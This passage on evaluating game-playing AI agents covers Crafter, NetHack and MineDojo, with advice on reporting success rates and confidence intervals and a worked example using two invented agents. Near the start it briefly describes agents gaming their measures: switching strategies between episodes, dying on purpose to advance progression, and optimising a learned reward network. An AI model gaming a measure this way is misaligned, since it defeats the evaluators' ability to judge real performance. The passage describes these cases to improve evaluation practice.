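A measure's advantage comes from being kept out of training, so it disappears once researchers train on the measure. An agent trained to raise the Crafter score could do so by switching between specialities from one episode to the next. One trained on *BALROG*'s progression could raise it in NetHack by running downstairs until it died. The Minecraft platform MineDojo offered a network trained on captioned gameplay videos both as a reward for agents and as a way to judge their success. If an agent learns to score well on that network, a high score is no longer independent evidence of success.

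*Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a general problem with benchmarks, since a task precise enough to score automatically is precise enough to optimise for. The paper points out that some platforms for evaluating agents are also used to train them.

Choosing settings by their score has a milder version of the same effect. If a researcher tries five equally good settings and reports the highest score, the published figure will be about 1.2 standard errors too high on average. Kim and colleagues report a standard error of 0.92 points for their agent's score, so the bias at that standard error would be about one point. Retesting the chosen setting with new training runs removes the bias.

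The Crafter score uses the same 22 success rates as return, so it is not a fully independent check, even for agents that never trained on the score. A better check measures something the reward doesn't count, such as whether the agent can follow an instruction, stay alive after its last achievement, or find iron on a map where iron is scarce.

### The case for a single number

Researchers have good reasons to keep publishing a single number. It takes little computation, lets them compare methods from different laboratories, and gives them a shared target. Return and score also rank published Crafter agents in nearly the same order, so when the differences between agents are large, it hardly matters which one a paper uses.

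Kapoor and colleagues accept much of this, although they favour supplementing benchmarks with a few long, realistic tasks that people inspect in detail. They say such evaluations are hard to reproduce and can't cleanly rank agents, because luck in a single run may outweigh the difference between two systems. In one of their evaluations, an agent built a phone app and published it in Apple's App Store. That run cost about $1,000, which is too expensive to repeat hundreds of times for every new method.

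Choosing a single measure in advance also protects against selective reporting. With 22 success rates, a researcher can nearly always find one that favours the new agent. If a researcher compared two identical agents on each achievement separately, at the usual 5% significance level, about one of the 22 comparisons would show a statistically significant difference by chance.

These are reasons to name a main measure before the experiment and to keep return or score in the abstract, but not to omit the success rates, which the environment already records and which are easy to report. Readers can compute either average from the rates, but can't work backward from an average.

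### A reporting procedure for two invented agents

Suppose a research group wants to compare agent D, produced by its new method, with an older agent, C. Both learned from Crafter's standard reward.

The group should start by writing down a claim specific enough to test, such as "D is more likely to make an iron pickaxe and mine a diamond on a new map", so that it knows which figures would count against it. "D is better at Crafter" is too vague, because it leaves open how much collecting a sapling matters.

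The group trains each method ten times and tests every trained agent on the same 20 new maps, which gives 200 episodes per method. All the success rates follow, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Achievement | Agent C | Agent D |
|---|---|---|
| Twelve basic achievements, each | 100% (98–100) | 100% (98–100) |
| Collect a sapling | 100% (98–100) | 40% (33–47) |
| Place a plant | 100% (98–100) | 20% (15–26) |
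| Make a wood sword | 100% (98–100) | 30% (24–37) |
| Wake up | 100% (98–100) | 70% (63–76) |
| Defeat a skeleton | 60% (53–67) | 80% (74–85) |
| Collect iron | 50% (43–57) | 85% (79–89) |
| Make an iron pickaxe | 10% (7–15) | 60% (53–67) |
| Make an iron sword | 5% (3–9) | 20% (15–26) |
| Collect a diamond | 2% (1–5) | 40% (33–47) |
| Eat a ripe plant | 10% (7–15) | 2% (1–5) |

Leaving health aside, C has the higher return, 17.4 against 16.5, and D has the higher score, 60.6% against 57.6%. This is because C averages 2.4 more achievements than D on saplings, the wood sword and waking up, while D averages 1.5 more on everything else, as the table shows. With either average, the results support the group's claim about iron pickaxes and diamonds, but they don't show that D is better at everything.

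These intervals treat the 200 episodes as independent, so they are too narrow if one training run went unusually well. A real report should also calculate intervals by resampling whole training runs. Because both agents played the same maps, the group can compare them map by map, much as Yi and colleagues compared agents within the same Minecraft worlds.

The group should also report how far each episode got, which success rates don't show. Every episode by either agent gets at least as far as a stone pickaxe. C stops there in 50% of its episodes, stops at iron in 40%, stops at an iron pickaxe in 8% and reaches a diamond in 2%. D stops at a stone pickaxe in 15%, at iron in 25% and at an iron pickaxe in 20%, and it reaches a diamond in 40%. An average depth wouldn't show that D still fails to find iron in 15% of its episodes.

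The return, the score and the success rates should all come from these 200 episodes, with learning switched off. Results from all of training belong in a separate table on learning speed.

If the group also wants to claim that D beats people, it needs to compare D with players who have the same aim, view of the game and time limit. Yi and colleagues made a similar comparison for the diamond stage in Minecraft. Thirty volunteers used the same commands as the agent and had the same information about the world, shown as a 3D picture instead of a list. They succeeded in 22 of 30 attempts, compared with 11 of 30 for DeepSeek v4.1 Flash.

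Agents that can read instructions also need to know the aim, because comparing them with people would be unfair if only one group knew what counted as success. When Peng and colleagues told GPT-6 Astra that a justified stop would count as completing the task, it decided correctly at 79% of failed checks, up from 23%, but it also made more mistakes when it should have continued.

Finally, the group should keep at least one measure out of training. It could show people 40 pairs of episodes, each with one by C and one by D on the same map, without revealing which agent is which or how much reward either collected, and ask which player is better at mining and making tools. If they choose D in 28 of the 40 pairs, that is 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 55% to 82%. The group should fix the question and the number of pairs before anyone watches an episode. If it uses the answers to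 choose between versions of D, it will need new viewers and new episodes to test the version it chose.
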